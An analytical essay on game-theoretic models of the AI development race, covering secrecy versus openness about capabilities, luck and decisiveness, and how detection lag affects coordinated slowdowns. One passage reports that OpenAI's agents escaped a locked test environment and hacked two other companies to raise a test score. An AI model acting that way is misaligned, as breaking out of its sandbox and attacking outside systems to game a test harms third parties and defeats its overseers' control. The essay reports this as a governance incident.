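At μ = 20, the race is about 15 times as dangerous when competitors know each other's capabilities as when they don't, but neither risk is very large. Secrecy reduces the risk by the most percentage points when μ is about 3.3, from 27% to 12%.

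This would make a leaderboard with competing models a few points apart about the worst information AI companies could have. News that one company was far ahead would be less dangerous, since the leader could be careful without losing its lead and the others would have little reason to chase it. A regulator might therefore want to publish large leads and keep small ones secret. But companies that knew this policy would take silence to mean that the race was close, just as Grossman's buyers assume that an unlabelled box of apples is empty.

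### When public information is safer

Armstrong and colleagues state in their abstract that danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, but their formulas show that this is not always true.

When two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 0.5, both choose a safety level of 0.5 if they have no information, so the risk is 0.50. With private information, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/1.5. The more capable team has an average capability of 1/3, which gives an average safety of 0.22 and a risk of 0.78. With public information, the leader's safety is twice its lead. The average lead is 1/6, which gives an average safety of 0.33 and a risk of 0.67. Having no information is still safest, but public information is now safer than private information.

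There are two reasons for the reversal. When μ is this small, all teams are weak, so private information loses its main advantage, which is that strong teams are careful. Lower enmity also helps more when teams know each other's capabilities. A follower that does not much mind losing will let a careful leader win, so halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles the safety that a leader can maintain with a small lead. Under private information, the same change raises a team's safety by only a third, from x/2 to x/1.5.

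If enmity is below 1 and μ is no larger than the enmity, public information is always safer than private information. At an enmity of 0.5, private information becomes safer only when μ exceeds 5/3.

When enmity is very low, the advantage of public information can be much larger than 11 percentage points. With an enmity of 0.1 and μ = 0.3, the risk is 82% under private information and 30% under public information. Teams that barely care who wins still take the 82% risk because each knows that weaker teams are less careful. The scores are so close together that if a team became a little safer, it would lose to many of these weaker teams. It accepts more risk partly to keep a more reckless team from winning. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause for a similar reason, that less careful developers would take the lead.

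So Armstrong and colleagues suggest keeping information secret only when capability matters a lot or enmity is high, and encouraging teams to share it when both are low. It is hard to say which situation AI companies are in. Enmity might be fairly low between two American companies that share some investors and whose staff move between them, but it would be high between governments that each fear the other's domination. As for μ, nobody has measured how much capability a company gives up by being completely safe, or knows what being completely safe would involve.

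### Enmity and the number of teams

Information sometimes matters less than other features of the race, such as the number of teams. With an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0 to 60% with no information, and to about 67% with either private or public information. At that point, secrecy about rivals makes almost no difference, but merging some of the teams would greatly reduce the risk.

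Under private information, adding teams can raise or lower the risk, depending on μ. When μ is 10, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. When μ is 4, the same change raises the risk from 8% to 33%.

Reducing enmity always makes the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. Bova and colleagues study the windfall clause, under which companies promise to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. Suppose that two teams with an enmity of 1 each promise half of the prize, and value the donations as much as their own profits. The loser then gets half the value of winning, so the teams' effective enmity is 0.5. With μ = 2 and public information, the risk falls from 42% to 23%. Keeping capabilities secret, without the clause,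 would only reduce it to 33%. The clause's effect depends on how much the teams value the donations, and if they value them at nothing, their effective enmity stays at 1.

### Information hazards

Armstrong and colleagues call their result an example of an *information hazard*. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines this as a risk from spreading true information, such as the blueprint of a nuclear weapon, that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom catalogues such harms but does not assess how common they are or how they compare with the information's benefits, so calling something an information hazard does not settle whether to keep it secret.

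In Bostrom's catalogue, the race best fits the *unveiling hazard*. Some arrangements work only while people do not know how they will fare. For instance, people who might fall ill will share the cost of treatment through insurance, but those who knew they would stay healthy would have no selfish reason to join. Similarly, in the no-information race, every team might win, so every team has a reason to make winning safe. Once the teams find out which of them are weak, the weak ones lose most of that reason.

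The teams themselves would also be better off on average not knowing, so before learning anything, both would choose to stay ignorant. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team's average payoff is half the winner's average safety. With μ = 2, that payoff is 0.50 with no information, 0.33 with private information and 0.29 with public information. But either team would benefit from secretly learning its rival's capability, so an agreement to stay ignorant would be difficult to keep.

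In this model, information about a rival changes how a team wants to act but not how good it is at building AI. But a company that reveals its capability may also help its rivals catch up. Bostrom points out that even demonstrating that something is possible can help others succeed at it. That would make the race closer, which strengthens the case for secrecy when enmity is high.

### Lies, repeated choices and agreements

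In the public-information scenario, the teams learn each other's true capabilities. If they had to rely on each other's word, both would want the gap to look larger than it is. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the real lead is 0.2. If both teams know this, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the follower's is 0.2, so the risk is 60%. If the leader convinces the follower that the lead is 0.4, the follower raises its safety to 0.4, and the leader can raise its own to 0.6 and still win. A follower can also gain by pretending to be weaker, because the leader then takes more precautions and the follower can overtake it. Either lie would lower the risk to about 40%. But every leader would claim a big lead and every follower would claim to be weak, so neither would have much reason to believe the other, as in Fearon's model of states on the edge of war.

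People may also react to a gap differently from the teams in the model, where both the leader and the follower become more careful as the gap grows. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Players who were ahead tended to choose the unsafe option less often, as the model would predict, though this effect was only borderline significant. Players who had fallen behind chose it more often. However, each player's risks were their own, whereas followers in the model are restrained mainly by the risk of a shared disaster. Every player could also see the rival's moves, so the experiment does not show whether secrecy would have helped.

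The teams in the model choose their safety level once and cannot respond to what their rivals do, which is why Fudenberg and Koh group the model with static games. A real company can slow down when it sees a competitor slow down, and speed up again if the competitor does. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's own game can also change speed at any time, and in that game hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a safe pace.

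The teams in the model also cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that coordination could let teams escape a dangerous equilibrium, and that secrecy can hinder this by making trust harder to build. This is a serious problem for their advice to keep capabilities secret when enmity is high, because that is when teams trust each other least and most need an agreement. Bova and colleagues find that knowing everyone's capabilities often makes companies more willing to join a windfall clause, even though the same knowledge can make them more reckless without one.

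The abstract of the journal version, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), *Racing to the precipice*, says the results would point to ways of making AI development safer if they held up in more realistic models, a condition that was not in the earlier abstract. One unrealistic assumption is that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that if the better team can lose through bad luck, public information may be safer than private information even when enmity is high.

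## The view that openness is safer unless a small lead decides the race

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the other rules of the two-team baseline model but add luck, so the higher score no longer guarantees a win. They conclude that the race is usually safer when competitors know each other's capabilities, and that secrecy is safer only when small leads nearly always decide who wins. They are right that luck makes close races much less dangerous, but their comparison of openness with secrecy is less reliable because it uses a formula that doesn't quite fit their game.

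### Adding luck to the race

A team's score, k, is still its capability minus its safety level. Team i now beats team j with probability

exp(m·k_i) / (exp(m·k_i) + exp(m·k_j)),

where exp is the exponential function and m is the race's *decisiveness*. Only the difference between the scores matters. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss, and as m grows, the race becomes more and more like the baseline model.

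| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Chance of winning with a lead of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% |
| 3 | 57% | 95% |
| 6 | 65% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 88% | almost 100% |

A team that drops every precaution gains a lead of 1 over an equally capable rival that takes all of them. At m = 6, a lead that large almost always wins, so the race is already quite decisive, even though a small lead wins only about two times in three.

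*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses the same kind of contest to model two countries that can each pause or race. It measures uncertainty with σ, which corresponds to 1/m. A country that races while its rival pauses gets a boost of 0.15/σ. If the countries are equally capable, that would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 54% when σ is 1, and to 95% when σ is 0.05.

### The sharp jump in the reward for being first

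*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 blog post, explains why a race is so dangerous when the top team is certain to win. Suppose two developers split their resources between safety and capability, and whoever spends more on capability wins. A developer that is just behind can win by moving a tiny amount of money from safety to capability. This makes its system very slightly more dangerous but raises its chance of winning from 0 to 100%. That trade is always worth making, so each developer keeps cutting safety to get ahead of the other.

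Luck removes the jump. Consider two equally capable teams that know they are equal and both choose a safety level of s. Near a tie, cutting safety by ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε × m/4. Turning a loss into a win is worth se, where e is enmity, so the gain is ε × mse/4. The loss is ε/2, because the team wins half the time anyway. Setting these equal gives

s = 2/(em),

or 1 if that is larger than 1. In the baseline model, equal teams take no precautions at all. With an enmity of 0.9, they choose a safety level of 0.37 if m is 6 and 0.74 if m is 3, and they are completely safe if m is below about 2.2.

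The blog post also gives a general test for when to cut corners. A developer should move resources from safety to capability only if

(relative fall in its chance of being safe) / (relative rise in its chance of winning) < (relative loss if its rival wins).

Suppose a small cut lowers the chance that a developer's AI is safe from 80% to 79.2%, a relative fall of 1%, and raises its chance of winning from 50% to 52%, a relative rise of 4%. The ratio is 0.25, so the cut is worthwhile if the developer expects a rival's victory to be at least about a quarter worse than its own. If the same cut raised its chance of winning only to 50.25%, the ratio would be 2, and the cut would be worthwhile only if a rival's victory were worse than a disaster.

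The loss on the right-hand side depends partly on how careful the rival is. A developer that learns its rival is reckless has more reason to cut corners to beat it. If it learns that the rival is much more careful than it is, it may do better by becoming more careful too, even if that means losing more often. The baseline model's warning applies only to information about capabilities, and the blog post's test suggests that learning a rival is careful would reduce the pressure to cut corners.

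Readers of the post disagreed about how far this applies to AI. One argued that sharp jumps mostly don't exist, because nobody is sure who will win and a company that comes second can still earn a lot. Another thought the bad incentives come mainly from steady rewards. A company that builds a slightly better model each round gets more money and staff for the next, so it has a reason to hurry even if there is no final prize, and even if luck affects who finishes first.

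### Learning that a race is close or lopsided

In the baseline model, revealing capabilities calms a lopsided race and makes a close one more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that luck weakens the second effect much more than the first. The model's equations give these risks for three gaps in capability, with an enmity of 0.9:

| Gap in capability | Disaster risk at m = 3 | At m = 6 | At m = 20 | If the higher score always wins |
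|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 63% | 89% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 46% | 54% | 44% |
| 1 | 9% | 10% | 4% | 0% |

Going from a certain win to m = 3 cuts the risk in a tied race by 74 percentage points. In a lopsided race, it raises the risk from 0 to 9%, because the follower is less careful than the leader and now sometimes wins. But the reduction in tied races is far larger, and close races are more common than lopsided ones when both capabilities are random.

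Luck makes less difference to risk under private information. A team that doesn't know its rival's capability already can't tell whether a small cut in safety will win the race, so its expected chance of winning has no sharp jump for luck to remove. The 2018 post makes the same point, that uncertainty about others' capabilities acts somewhat like uncertainty about who will win. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore expect risk to fall faster under public information as m falls, and eventually to drop below the risk under private information.

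### The switch at m = 6

They plot the risks for an enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, where μ is the highest possible capability. The lines for private and public information cross at m = 6. Private information is riskier below that point, and public information is riskier above it. An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), gives exact values on either side of the crossing. The draft lists the enmity as 0.2, but the values fit only 0.9. The first column and last row below come from the formulas.

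| Decisiveness | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 4 | 0% | 36% | 31% |
| m = 7 | 7% | 45% | 47% |
| Higher score always wins | 20% | 49% | 49% |

Having no information is much the safest. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that it is never riskier than private information, whatever the decisiveness.

The paper's example is meant to show that secrecy is safer in very decisive races, but in the last row, where the higher score always wins, the two risks are almost exactly equal. In this example, secrecy is safer only at intermediate levels of decisiveness. At m = 20, for instance, the risk under public information is about 55%.

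A different μ would give a different result at the extreme, where openness can still be safer if enmity is low and capabilities don't vary much. When μ is at least e + 1, the exact condition for public information to be riskier is

μ > ((e + 1)² + e²)/(3e).

With an enmity of 0.2, for example, μ has to exceed about 2.5.

### A problem with the comparison

Under the rules of the game, a team's chance of winning depends on the difference in scores, which are capabilities reduced by each team's precautions. The paper's private-information formula uses the difference in capabilities instead. Since scores are closer together than capabilities, luck matters more than the formula implies, which gives teams more reason to be careful.

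At m = 4, a numerical solution that uses scores throughout gives a risk of roughly 23% under private information, instead of 36%. That is lower than the 31% under public information, so secrecy is safer in this case, while the paper reports the opposite.

We can check an even less decisive race, with m = 1.5, by hand. If both teams start out completely safe under private information, the weakest possible team wins 27% of the time on average. Cutting its safety by ε would raise this chance by about 0.28ε. The team would gain 0.25ε in expected payoff from the higher chance of winning but lose 0.27ε from the added danger when it wins, so it stays completely safe. Stronger teams have even more to lose, so they stay safe too, and the risk of disaster is zero.

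Under public information, a team that learns it is 1 behind has only an 18% chance of winning. The same cut would raise that chance by 0.22ε, a gain worth 0.20ε, against a loss of only 0.18ε, so the team cuts its safety, and it sometimes wins. In a race with a lot of luck, the danger comes from followers who know they will probably lose but still have a chance, and telling them how far behind they are makes them more reckless.

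So the switch at m = 6 is probably an artifact of the formula, at least for this μ and enmity. All the risks shrink as luck grows, and in the m = 1.5 race even the follower who is 1 behind needs to cut safety only a little. A weaker version of the view therefore still holds. If small leads don't decide the race, openness about capabilities can't do much harm, and benefits that the model leaves out could easily outweigh that harm.

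One such benefit is correcting mistakes. Even under private information, teams in the model know the true range of their rival's capability and how likely each value is, but real developers may be wrong about both. If m is 6 and enmity is 0.9, a team with a real lead of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.63 when both teams know about the lead, but only 0.37 when it wrongly believes that they are tied. Publishing the truth would make this team safer, but it would make a team less safe if that team thought it was ahead and was really tied. So the case for openness is strongest if developers tend to overestimate their rivals. That seems plausible when they hear about breakthroughs more often than failures, but the model can't establish it.

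### When followers gamble

The follower's choice is also central to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), which models two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and can see both its own level and its rival's. In every round, a state either waits or uses the technology, and it can choose a weaker version that it understands better. At the third level, it can use the technology with no risk of disaster, so a state at a lower level may prefer to wait, which is impossible in the baseline model.

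Whether a gap is more dangerous than a tie depends on two things. One is enmity. The other is how well the follower's inferior technology works, measured by the chance that using it settles the race in a given round. Under the conditions that Stafford and colleagues analyse, what matters is the product of the two:

- **Low:** neither state uses the technology until it is safe, so there is no risk in either case.
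- **Middling:** the follower waits, but both states would take some risk if it caught up. A tie is more dangerous.
- **High:** the follower gambles on technology that it barely understands. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a version that it understood better, so a tie is safer.

This is nearly the reverse of the baseline model, in which a tie between bitter rivals is the worst case. The difference comes from the option to wait. Two tied states can each hope to reach the safe version first, so neither has to gamble now. A follower that expects to lose if it waits has a reason to gamble. The leader may then take more risk as well, because winning quickly can prevent the follower from causing a disaster.

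Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment also chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. But the experiment doesn't show whether real followers give up when the gap is very large, as followers in *Safety Not Guaranteed* do if their technology has little chance of working.

These results make it hard to generalize about what would happen if rivals could no longer keep secrets. Stafford and colleagues expect bitter rivals to be more careful when they are equally capable than when one is behind. But openness would help weak followers become capable enough to gamble, and it would give a state with a temporary lead a reason to use that lead before others copied its methods. The effect depends largely on whether openness reveals only how good a system is or also how to build it.

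A follower might also accept a deal in which it agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Stafford and Trager (2022) study such pacts in *The IAEA Solution*. When the rewards for leading are high, whether a pact can prevent a race depends on the size of the gap between leader and follower. Rivals would need at least a rough idea of that gap to know whether a deal was possible.

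### When the loser can also cause a disaster

So far, only the winner's safety has mattered. This makes sense if one developer suddenly builds a far more powerful system and the race ends there. If progress is gradual, the loser may have a dangerous system too. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by making overall safety a weighted average, with weight γ on the winner's safety and 1 − γ on the loser's. They let γ range from 1, as before, down to 0.5, where both teams' safety counts equally.

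One might expect teams to be more careful if their safety matters even when they lose. But with no information, each team's safety level is multiplied by

γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e).

With an enmity of 0.9 and equal weights, this is 0.55, so teams take about half as many precautions. When m = 10 and μ = 1.44, the risk rises from 11% to 51%.

The reason is that a team bears the full loss in its chance of winning when it takes precautions, but now gets less of the benefit. If it wins, overall safety depends partly on its rival, and if it loses, its precautions mostly make safer a rival's victory that it barely values. Countries that cut their carbon emissions face a similar problem, since each pays for its own cuts but shares the benefit with everyone else.

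A second reason applies when teams know their own capabilities. The loser is usually the weaker team, and weaker teams tend to be less careful, so giving the loser more weight makes their recklessness count for more. If enmity is below 1, the weakest teams partly offset this by becoming more careful, because they now have some reason to make a rival's victory safe. But Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the total risk still rises, and in their simulations it also rises under public information.

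This extension matters for AI because several companies already have advanced models. Even if luck keeps a small lead from deciding the race, companies are still tempted to rely on each other's caution, and publishing capabilities wouldn't remove that temptation.

### How decisive is the AI race in 2026?

The leading models are close in capability. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, combines benchmarks of coding, science and other work into an index. On October 27, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57, and Google's best listed model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 50. A month later, the commentator Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI were "neck and neck", with both at 174 on another measure.

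Even these gaps depend on the test. When Artificial Analysis introduced its new index in October, the best closed model's lead over the best open-weights model (one that anyone can download, or will be able to under the developer's plans) grew from 3 points to 12. Companies also hold stronger models they have not released, such as Anthropic's Model 4, so public scores may not show who is leading.

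More importantly, we can't infer from a small gap whether a small lead would decide the race. That depends on how often the company slightly ahead ends up winning and what it would win, and we can't learn either from scores taken before the race has finished. We also can't convert index points into the model's units, because nobody knows how many points a company would lose by being completely safe.

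Emery, Park and Trager suggest judging decisiveness by how developers make progress. If they are searching through many ideas without knowing which will work, luck matters and decisiveness is low. If they only need to scale up known methods with more computing power, the company that is ahead will probably stay ahead. Decisiveness would be especially high if everyone expected a system to gain transformative abilities suddenly at a certain scale. Current AI research involves both search and scaling. Companies buy enormous amounts of computing power because scaling works, but they also keep looking for better algorithms.

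The best argument that a small lead decides the race is that AI now speeds up AI research, almost twofold by Anthropic's private estimate. If better models make research faster, a small lead could grow. Suppose a leader works at 2 times the old speed and a follower at 1.8 times, and the follower starts three months of old-speed work behind. After a year, the gap is 5.4 months of such work. The follower would then need 3 months to reach the leader's current position, compared with 1.7 months at the start. That advantage is real, but it would hardly settle the race within a year. For a small lead to be decisive, the difference in speed would have to keep growing, or the leader would have to reach something it could use to shut others out.

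There is some market evidence on the other side. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. This has raised fears that AI models will become a commodity, with customers choosing mostly on price. Being first would then be worth less, and companies would have less reason to take risks for a small lead. But Cloutier and colleagues warn against measuring the gap over time with one fixed set of benchmarks, since each benchmark belongs to a particular era of models.

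I suspect a small lead doesn't decide much in the race for ordinary customers, because a company can be a few months behind and still sell a great deal. A small lead could matter much more in a race to automate AI research completely. The limited effect of a lead in the customer race is weak evidence for publishing capabilities, since the same companies are in both races and may be alarmed about the research race by a score that they find reassuring about the race for customers.

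Companies' beliefs about m also matter more than its true value. A company that thinks a one-month lead will decide the race will cut corners to get that lead, even if the company is wrong. In a summary of their work for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager noted that leading AI labs regularly published results on capabilities and still invested heavily in safety, contrary to the baseline model's prediction. They took this as a sign that the labs did not see the race as very decisive. The labs might have had other reasons to invest in safety, such as their reputations, and many of their employees now think a decisive moment is much closer.

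## The view that slowing down requires seeing rivals' progress

In the static race models, each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot react afterward. It would most like to know its rival's capability, which is a hidden characteristic. A slowdown, however, lasts for months or years, and either side can quietly speed up again at any point. Companies that want to slow down together therefore need to know how fast the other is going, which is a hidden action.

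If a company breaks its promise to slow down, it gains only a day if its rival notices the next day and speeds up too, but it may gain a year's lead, and the profits that come with it, if the rival takes a year to notice. The *detection lag* is the time it takes a developer's rivals to learn that it has changed speed. On this view, a promise to slow down will hold only if the lag is short, so rivals have to see each other's progress, including on unreleased models. However, the static models suggest that the same information can make a close race more dangerous.

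### What industry leaders and staff asked for in 2026

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that a slightly slower pace might be good but would require coordination. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reports that he answered "I think so" when asked in another session whether he would support a pause if every company and country joined. Hassabis had declined to sign a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, partly because he couldn't see who would monitor it.

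Dario Amodei, who was on stage with Hassabis, also preferred the slower timeline. When the moderator told him he could just slow down, Amodei replied, according to a World Economic Forum transcript, that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that it would be very hard to have an enforceable agreement with them. If those adversaries couldn't buy American chips, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that they could work it out. In January, he saw enforcement as a problem between countries and thought leading companies could manage without it.

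Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, and he offered the pause as a sign of how seriously he took the incident. A competitor that wanted to match the pause would have had to take his word for when it began and ended.

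A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. The full text appears in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi. The signatories write that competitive pressure discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to back work with other countries on the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would require, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

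The statement also doesn't specify the tools or mention verification by name, though some signatories did. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted companies to be more open about their training runs, their internal use of models and the pace of their progress. He added that openness at home wouldn't solve an international race, which would need "credible, verifiable international coordination". His colleague Geoff Penington pointed out that competition law could hinder a coordinated slowdown. By a count that thezvi quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, was absent.

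By September, Amodei thought that companies had to be checked too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a more capable group of agents behaving like OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because current models are good enough to teach researchers a lot about alignment. His plan relies mainly on embedded evaluators to make promises about pace verifiable. These are outside assessors with nearly the same access as a developer's own staff. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else, but some kinds of coordination between companies would need government help. Amodei mentions that compliance would be hard to verify in agreements with authoritarian states, but he doesn't explain in the plan's summary how to overcome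 this.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed putting embedded evaluators and speed limits into law. He also welcomed a new hotline between the United States and China for reporting incidents. A hotline would help each country learn about the other's incidents, but not how fast the other was developing AI.

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator with no penalties behind it can only report what it sees. Whether a report is enough depends on what a company's competitors would do after reading it.

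### When a rival can respond

Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, open *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* with Amodei's essay and ask when companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their game, two companies each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), which they can change at any moment. A company's capability is the sum of its past progress, so racing for two time units adds 2.

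The *safety threshold* is how much capability researchers and institutions know how to handle. It rises at a constant speed, g, between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more capable company is above the threshold, and it would end both companies' profits forever. The *hazard*, λ, is the rate at which this happens. At a hazard of 0.15, the chance of disaster is about 14% per time unit. The general model lets the hazard rise as capability gets further ahead of safety, but a constant hazard makes the arithmetic easier. *Pacing* means advancing at the same speed as the threshold, g.

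A company with capability A and a rival with capability B earns a profit of

exp(αA − βB)

at each moment, where α is larger than β. Its own progress raises its profit, its rival's progress lowers it, and equal progress by both raises both profits. Companies discount future profits at a rate of r.

Suppose that g = 0.5, α = 0.4, β = 0.2, r = 0.3 and λ = 0.15. These numbers are purely illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them for AI companies. The companies start level, on the safety threshold, with a current profit of 1. If both pace forever, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.1, and the discounted total is 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5. If both race forever, profits grow twice as fast, but the companies might not survive to collect them. The total is 1/(0.3 + 0.15 − 0.2) = 4. Similar calculations give the payoffs when only one of them races:

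| A company's payoff if it... | Rival paces forever | Rival races forever |
|---|---|---|
| paces forever | 5 | 2.2 |
| races forever | 6.7 | 4 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios and Transformer describe. Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 4, although both would prefer 5.

But the table assumes that each company commits to one speed forever. A real company that saw its rival racing would be unlikely to settle for 2.2. If it sped up as soon as its rival did, the rival would get 4, less than the 5 it would have had by keeping its promise. So if both companies can see each other's speed and respond, each is better off pacing as long as the other does, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination problem.

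Companies can fail to coordinate on slowing down even if they see each other's progress perfectly. The danger depends on the more capable company, so if two companies are equally capable and one races, the other would lose profit by slowing down and make nobody safer. If each expects the other to race, both race.

A company that is ahead is in a slightly better position, because the danger depends on its own speed until the rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, with different numbers, in which the leader is slightly ahead. Racing on is worth 0.345 to the leader. Slowing down until the rival draws level is worth 0.340 if the two then race, and about 0.370 if they then pace together. So whether the Davos moderator gave Amodei good business advice by telling him he could just slow down depended on what his competitors would have done after catching up.

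### How long cheating can stay hidden

So far, each company could always see the other's capability. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a model stays secret inside the company for a period L before its release, when it becomes visible and starts to affect profits and danger. A company that secretly speeds up is therefore found out after L. Its rival then speeds up too, but the rival's faster models take another L to come out. During that second period, the cheater sells better and better models while its rival's products still improve at the old pace.

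The payoff from cheating has two parts, both counted from the moment when the cheater's faster models begin to come out:

- While the rival's products still improve at the old pace, the cheater's profits grow at a rate of 0.4 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. This happens to cancel the discount rate, so only the hazard reduces their value. A period of L is worth (1 − e^(−0.15L))/0.15.
- Once the rival's faster models arrive, both companies race. That is worth 4, as before, multiplied by e^(−0.15L) because the cheater may not survive that long.

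Adding these gives

6.667 − 2.667e^(−0.15L).

With no lag, cheating is worth 4. As the lag grows, its value approaches 6.667, the payoff from racing against a rival that never responds. It passes 5, the value of pacing, at a lag of about 3.13 time units. Both companies can keep their promises out of self-interest as long as the lag is shorter than that. Beyond that point, each expects to gain by cheating, and the slowdown collapses.

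The lag matters so much because the rival's response can stop a cheater's lead from growing but can't remove it. At the critical lag, the cheater has built up a lead of 0.5 × 3.13 = 1.57 units of capability by the time the rival responds in the market. For as long as both race, the cheater keeps this lead and earns about 37% more at every moment than it would if they were level.

The lag matters only for some hazards, however. In the example, pacing is always worth 5, and the other payoffs change as follows:

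| Hazard | Cheating if the rival responds immediately | Cheating if the rival never responds | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 20 | None |
| 0.12 | 4.5 | 8.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.15 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 3.1 |
| 0.18 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| 0.25 | 2.9 | 4.0 | Any |

The general result has the same three cases. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.1 here, a company does better by racing than by pacing even when its rival responds immediately. Monitoring can't sustain a slowdown in this case because the companies don't want one. If the hazard is at least (1 − g)α, which is 0.2 here, a company does better by pacing even if its rival would never find out about cheating, so pacing can last without monitoring. The length of the lag determines whether pacing can last only when the hazard is between these two values.

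(When the hazard depends on how far capability is ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an *effective hazard*, the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable. The middle case then also requires the hazard never to reach the upper limit, however far ahead capability gets.)

So slowing down doesn't always require seeing rivals' progress. It does when the danger is large enough for companies to prefer a joint slowdown but too small to stop them from cheating on one. Many people in the industry talk as if they were in this position, saying they would slow down if everyone did but can't do it alone.

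A slowdown needs less monitoring when safety research moves faster. If the threshold rises at 0.4 instead of 0.5, the longest tolerable lag falls from 3.1 to 1.2 time units. If it rises at 0.6, the lag can be as long as 10.3. Faster safety research means that a pacing company gives up less growth and a cheater builds up its lead more slowly. A government that couldn't shorten the lag could therefore try to support a slowdown by funding safety research.

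Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before release, for instance through embedded evaluators. This would shorten the lag before rivals see that progress. In the model, a shorter lag never makes pacing harder, but their other paper on the subject shows that this result depends on whether a company that has slowed down can speed up again.

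### Waiting for the rival to stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two companies that advance at full speed until they stop, and can never start again. The danger comes from further development, so it disappears when both have stopped, while the profits from what they have already built continue. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, a capability above the safety threshold stays dangerous during a pause.

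If companies can immediately see when a rival stops, the danger has a limit. A company whose rival has already stopped could continue alone, which would raise its profits at some percentage rate but carry some hazard. It prefers to stop once the hazard exceeds that rate. When two companies reach this point together, each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop too, so neither goes further. The same argument works for more than two companies.

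Now suppose that news of a stop takes a random time to arrive. If it usually takes very long, a company that stops may fall far behind before its rival follows, so both may race until disaster, which is certain to happen eventually. If news travels quickly, both companies always stop in the end, but each would like to stop second. They overshoot the point where they would have stopped with perfect information, and the average overshoot is at most proportional to the delay.

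So far, each company has been sure that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next allow for the possibility that the rival is reckless and will never stop. *Trust* is the probability a company assigns to its rival being rational. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that the danger is already high enough for two rational companies to stop immediately if each were sure that the other would.

When trust is low, both companies race until disaster. At intermediate levels, both may stop immediately or both may race until disaster, depending on what they expect of each other. When trust is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever, and the probability that they do falls to about a quarter each time the odds that a rival is rational double.

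At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can first make early stopping impossible and then make it possible again. In a simplified version with invented numbers, α, β and r stay at 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, but the hazard rises to 0.5. If both companies stop immediately, each gets 1/0.3 = 3.33. Against a reckless rival, a company gets 1.67 by racing forever but only 1 by stopping, because its profits then shrink as the rival advances, while the danger remains.

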